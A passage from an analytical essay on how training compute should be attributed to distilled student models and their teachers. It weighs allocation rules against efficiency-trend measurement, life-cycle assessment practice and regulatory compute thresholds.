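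These rules give R1-Distill-Qwen-32B about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, half of the total calculated earlier, because they leave out the compute for its teachers.

Epoch AI's figure for R1 illustrates the practice, since it includes the reinforcement learning. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the sum of V3's total, 3.4 × 10^24, and Erdil's early estimate for the reinforcement learning, 6.1 × 10^23. The GPU-hours that DeepSeek published later suggest a total of at most 3.6 × 10^24 for R1, which also rounds to 4 × 10^24.

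Epoch AI estimates that generating Phi-4's synthetic data took 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 25% as much compute as pretraining. This implies that GPT-4o has about 180 billion active parameters if Microsoft kept every generated token, and fewer if it discarded some. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of Phi-4's total, following its own rule.

Developers of closed models don't publish token counts, so the models' compute has to be estimated another way. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, estimated from benchmark scores. The method fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then finds the compute that matches the closed model's score. If the closed model had a teacher, the result is neither the student's compute nor the teacher's. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute.

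When a model family has several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to list the one that used the most compute, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. This often leaves out small distilled models, so a trend drawn from the database may underrepresent them relative to the market.

### How a missing teacher looks like an efficiency gain

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. If one model took 10^25 FLOP to train and an equally capable model took 10^24 a year later, that is a tenfold gain. The calculated gain is still tenfold if the second model learned from the first, even though the second then required the first model's compute too.

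DistilBERT is a small language model distilled from Google's BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI. Counting only the student's training gives a gain of about 33 times. Including BERT's training brings the total to 103% of the original, so there is no gain in training compute. DistilBERT's users did gain a model that is smaller and faster to run.

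In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho argues that with both distillation and synthetic data, analysts who count only the small model's training will measure a large efficiency gain that partly reflects the uncounted larger model. Ho adds that such gains don't help anyone advance the frontier. If the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can produce a model of similar ability with less compute, but a developer still wouldn't know how to get a better model from another 10^25 FLOP.

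The size of the error follows from the formula that researchers use. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then write

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from families of models that share a training recipe. Among models that set a new record for capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

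If the recorded compute is too low by a factor of r, the estimate of b is too high by k × ln(r). For the student in the worked example, r is about 800 if all three layers should count, so the estimate of b is 1.1 points too high, equal to almost four years of measured progress. If only the generation compute is missing, r is about 18 and the error equals about 20 months of progress.

An error of the same size in every model would not change the trend, because b would be too high by the same amount each year. The trend is wrong only if the missing share grows. If the recorded figure is correct at first but the true total is four times as large two years later, the measured annual gain is twice the real one, and a real improvement of 3 times a year looks like 6 times. Distillation and synthetic data have become more common since 2023, so the measured trend is likely to overstate the real gain.

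### How large the effect might be

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason. When they included them, the estimated annual gain went from about 6 times to about 5. The rounded values of k and b printed for the second estimate would give about 6, so the two estimates are practically the same. They also looked at the models with the highest b at each point in time, where distilled students should stand out most. Depending on which family they used to estimate k, the gain was 4, 8 or 30 times a year without distilled models and 4, 9 or 30 with them.

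This is evidence against a large effect, but it isn't strong. The researchers could exclude only the models they knew or suspected were distilled, and developers often don't disclose distillation. For instance, the researchers think OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. They also had no way to decide how much synthetic data was too much, so the models they kept may include many with uncounted compute. The estimate of annual gains is also very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50 times.

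The effect could be larger for models that catch up with a level others have already reached. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, took a series of capability levels and found the models that reached each one with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level, and by about 60 in a weighted average. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, a spread that reflects the method more than progress in AI. One commenter argued that the results depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher dropped both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

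Scher thinks it is unprincipled to exclude distilled models from an estimate like this. Other developers trying to match a capability will normally be able to use existing models, so an estimate of how soon they can match it should include help from a teacher. That seems right for catch-up, provided the estimate isn't then used to predict how fast the best models will improve.

One of Scher's own checks shows how much the accounting can matter. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which came out about seven and a half months earlier, and used about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model is one of six students that learned from the two largest Qwen3 models. Pretraining those two teachers took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP together, while Qwen2.5-72B took 7.8 × 10^24. With both teachers included, the newer model used about 60% more compute than the older one.

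Most of the tenfold gain must have come from something other than the teachers, such as better pretraining data or the mixture-of-experts design. The student learned from them after its pretraining, and Scher found that the two base models were already very close on benchmarks.

Other research suggests that better data can explain large gains without a teacher. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a test in which researchers combined model designs and public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. None of the text improvements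 they tested came from synthetic data. However, they counted compute only as 6 × parameters × tokens, which leaves out the compute used to filter the text. Filtering may also matter less for large models.

Scale may explain the efficiency gains of earlier years. Researchers had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a factor of 10. They attributed less than another factor of 10 to innovations they didn't test. Much of the remaining gain appears only in large models. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. So a developer who adopts it once and then keeps training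 larger models seems to make algorithmic progress every year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up, puts progress at about 1.6 times a year when the data and the model's size stay fixed.

There is little direct evidence on how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 models reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold for graduate-level science questions and by far more for a mathematics test. Across a broader set of abilities, it guesses that the saving is several-fold and probably less than tenfold. Olmo 3, which partly relied on distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's effect in this case because Olmo 3 had other improvements too.

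Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, thinks distillation is the main reason why the compute needed to *run* a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. Leaving the teacher out of that figure is correct, because nobody has to run the teacher to use the student. It becomes an error when people quote the saving as one in training compute.

Some of the measured gain in training efficiency probably reflects compute that moved from the student to its teacher. This share is likely to be larger for small models catching up than for the best models. Nobody has a good estimate of it. A good estimate would require the teacher's compute for a large sample of students, which few developers publish.

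### Ten students and one teacher

Adding a teacher's compute to a student's total is simple if the teacher has one student. Suppose instead that Llama 3.1 405B teaches ten students like the one in the worked example and generates a separate trillion tokens for each. Training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Generating each student's text and training the student on it takes another 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The total for the teacher and all ten students is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

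| Allocation rule | Each student's total | Sum of the ten totals |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the teacher's full training to every student | 3.9 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| Charge none of it | 8.6 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| Divide it equally, 3.8 × 10^24 each | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| Charge what the student caused, if the teacher already existed | 8.6 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^24 |

If each student's total includes all of the teacher's training compute, each figure correctly gives the compute that went into that student and everything it depended on. But adding the ten totals counts the teacher's training ten times, so the sum is more than eight times the compute actually used. A database that also listed the teacher would count its training an eleventh time. If the teacher had learned from an older model, all eleven totals would include the older model's training.

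The rule also makes the tenth student appear to require as much compute as the first, when it adds about 2% to the compute Meta had already used for the teacher. A developer who wanted a low total would have a reason to choose a smaller teacher, train on ordinary text, or not disclose the use of a teacher.

One rule is to count none of a teacher's training compute toward the student. The European Commission does this for separate teachers, and it requires no information about a teacher's other students. The compute is still on record if the teacher has its own entry, but not every teacher will. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models by distilling a much larger one called Behemoth, and in 2025 it reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model. If a teacher is never released, its training compute can be missing from every public total.

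A developer can keep its count low under this rule by moving as much compute as possible from the student to the teacher. The optimiser in Busbridge and colleagues' study did this when the teacher's training compute was not counted.

**Dividing the teacher's compute equally** among its students makes the totals add up correctly, but each student's total then depends on how many other models were trained from the same teacher. A single student is assigned 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of the teacher's compute. With ten students, each is assigned 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and with a hundred, 3.8 × 10^23. As with a public corpus, nobody has a complete list of the students, so each figure would need a date showing when they were counted.

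Equal division would be easy to exploit if it were used to decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold. With four students, each student's total is about 1.03 × 10^25, just above the European Union's higher threshold. With five students, each total falls to 8.4 × 10^24. Meta could therefore bring four models below the threshold by training a fifth, even if the fifth were tiny and useless.

Dividing the teacher's training compute in proportion to the tokens each student uses makes that trick less effective. If nine students learn from 1 trillion tokens each and a tenth learns from 15 trillion, each of the nine is assigned 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the tenth is assigned 2.4 × 10^25. But a developer could still reduce its own model's share by having the teacher write a lot of text for some other model. Someone also has to decide whether a token that a student reads four times counts once or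 four times, and whether a teacher's probabilities count the same as written text.

Another question is whether the teacher should keep a share of its compute. Llama 3.1 405B is a product in its own right, with users who never train anything. Dividing its compute equally among eleven models would give each 3.4 × 10^24. For Qwen3, dividing the two teachers' pretraining compute among the six students gives each 2.0 × 10^24, which is more than the 8-billion-parameter model's own pretraining. If the teachers also keep equal shares, each model gets 1.5 × 10^24.

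One proposed rule counts only the compute that would not have been used without the student. Meta would have trained Llama 3.1 405B anyway, so for a student made later by another company, the rule counts only the student's own 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If Meta had trained the teacher solely for one student, the rule would also count all of the teacher's compute. This fits Busbridge and colleagues' finding that training a teacher for a single student isn't worthwhile.

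The rule fails in intermediate cases. Suppose Meta trains a teacher for ten planned students but would have trained it for nine. Removing any one student changes nothing, so under the rule none of them caused the teacher's training, although the ten together did. The Shapley value, a standard fix from game theory, averages what each student adds over every possible order of arrival. The first student to arrive adds all of the teacher's compute, and the others add none. Each student comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each is assigned a tenth of the compute, the same result as equal division.

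An outsider would also have to know what the developer intended. Any company could release its teacher with a short announcement and claim to have always intended it as a product.

### Shared costs in life-cycle assessment

People who measure the environmental footprint of products have argued for decades about how to divide the footprint of a process that makes several products. A dairy farm produces both milk and beef, for example, so the analyst has to decide how much of the cows' methane to assign to each. The international standard for life-cycle assessment, ISO 14044, sets an order of preference. The analyst should first try to avoid dividing the footprint, either by splitting the process into parts that serve one product each or by widening the study to cover all the products together. If that fails, the analyst should divide the footprint by a physical relationship, and only then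 by something else, such as the products' prices.

Much of a distilled model's compute passes the first test. The teacher's forward passes that generated text for only one student count toward that student, as do the student's own training updates. Only the compute used to train the teacher, and to generate any text that several students share, remains to be divided.

Tokens are the obvious physical measure for the teacher, and the standard would include those generated for customers. If the teacher generates 1 trillion tokens for a student and 99 trillion for customers over its lifetime, the student's share of the teacher's training compute is 1%, or 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half the compute used to generate the student's text. But someone has to guess the teacher's lifetime output while it is still in use. Analysts accept similar guesses for hardware when they spread the emissions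 from making a chip over the hours they expect it to run.

Life-cycle assessment also has counterparts to the other rules. A *consequential* study estimates what changes because of a decision, which is the same as counting the compute that a student caused. The "cut-off" method for recycled material assigns the burden of mining a metal to its first user and none of it to the next user, who gets the scrap. Casper and colleagues' exemption for open resources and the European Commission's exemption for public synthetic data work the same way.

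Morrison and colleagues' study of Olmo 3 is a useful example because much of the footprint is shared between models. The study reports 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide from generating data and filtering prompts for the whole family, a scope wide enough to avoid dividing the emissions. An analyst who wanted a footprint for one model would have to choose a rule for dividing them. An equal split among the four main models (two sizes, each in a Think and an Instruct version) would add about 170 tonnes to each. But Instruct used far less of the reasoning data than Think, so an equal split would probably assign it too much.

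### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Dividing the teacher's compute among its students makes no sense if the aim is to predict what a student can do, because a student doesn't get worse at chemistry when its teacher is used to train nine more. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward each student doesn't work well either, since it gives the 8-billion-parameter student a slightly higher total than its 405-billion-parameter teacher.

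Heim and Koessler (2024), in a different paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting the large pretraining run, because scaling laws relate that figure to capability. This avoids measuring a model again after every fine-tuning. But the usual laws describe ordinary training, and a distilled student should do better than they predict. One could correct for this by estimating how much compute ordinary training would need to produce an equally good model. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of five, which is within Epoch AI's rough guess, the student in the worked example matches an ordinary model trained with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is five times the student's update compute and about 1/160 of the total that includes the teacher's training. The factor of five is only an illustration, and it would differ from one ability to another. Still, the student's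 own compute looks like a much better starting point for estimating capability than the teacher's.

The compute needed to reproduce a distilled model includes the teacher's full compute, minus the compute behind anything the person reproducing it already has. Someone starting from nothing needs to train the teacher only once, whether they want one student or ten, so the figure for ten students is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP rather than ten times the figure for one. The number of students the original developer made doesn't affect this figure.

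For an energy footprint, division is the best of the four rules, because footprints are supposed to add up. If each of ten companies reports a tenth of the teacher's energy, the national total is right. If each reports all of it, the total is far too high, and if none does, someone has to check that the teacher's owner reported it. Dividing by tokens is fairer than dividing equally when students differ a lot in size or use. Measured energy is preferable where possible, since generating text uses more energy per operation than training does.

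When a company is deciding whether to train one more student, only the extra compute and energy matter. In Lambert and Luccioni's experiment, a new student could train on the teacher's stored answers without the teacher using any more energy.

Regulators can avoid some of these choices by assessing companies instead of models, an option Epoch AI suggests. A limit on a developer's total compute would count the teacher once, and any extra students would add to the total. The first version of New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach with its $100 million spending test. But a company that distils somebody else's model would still have a low total.
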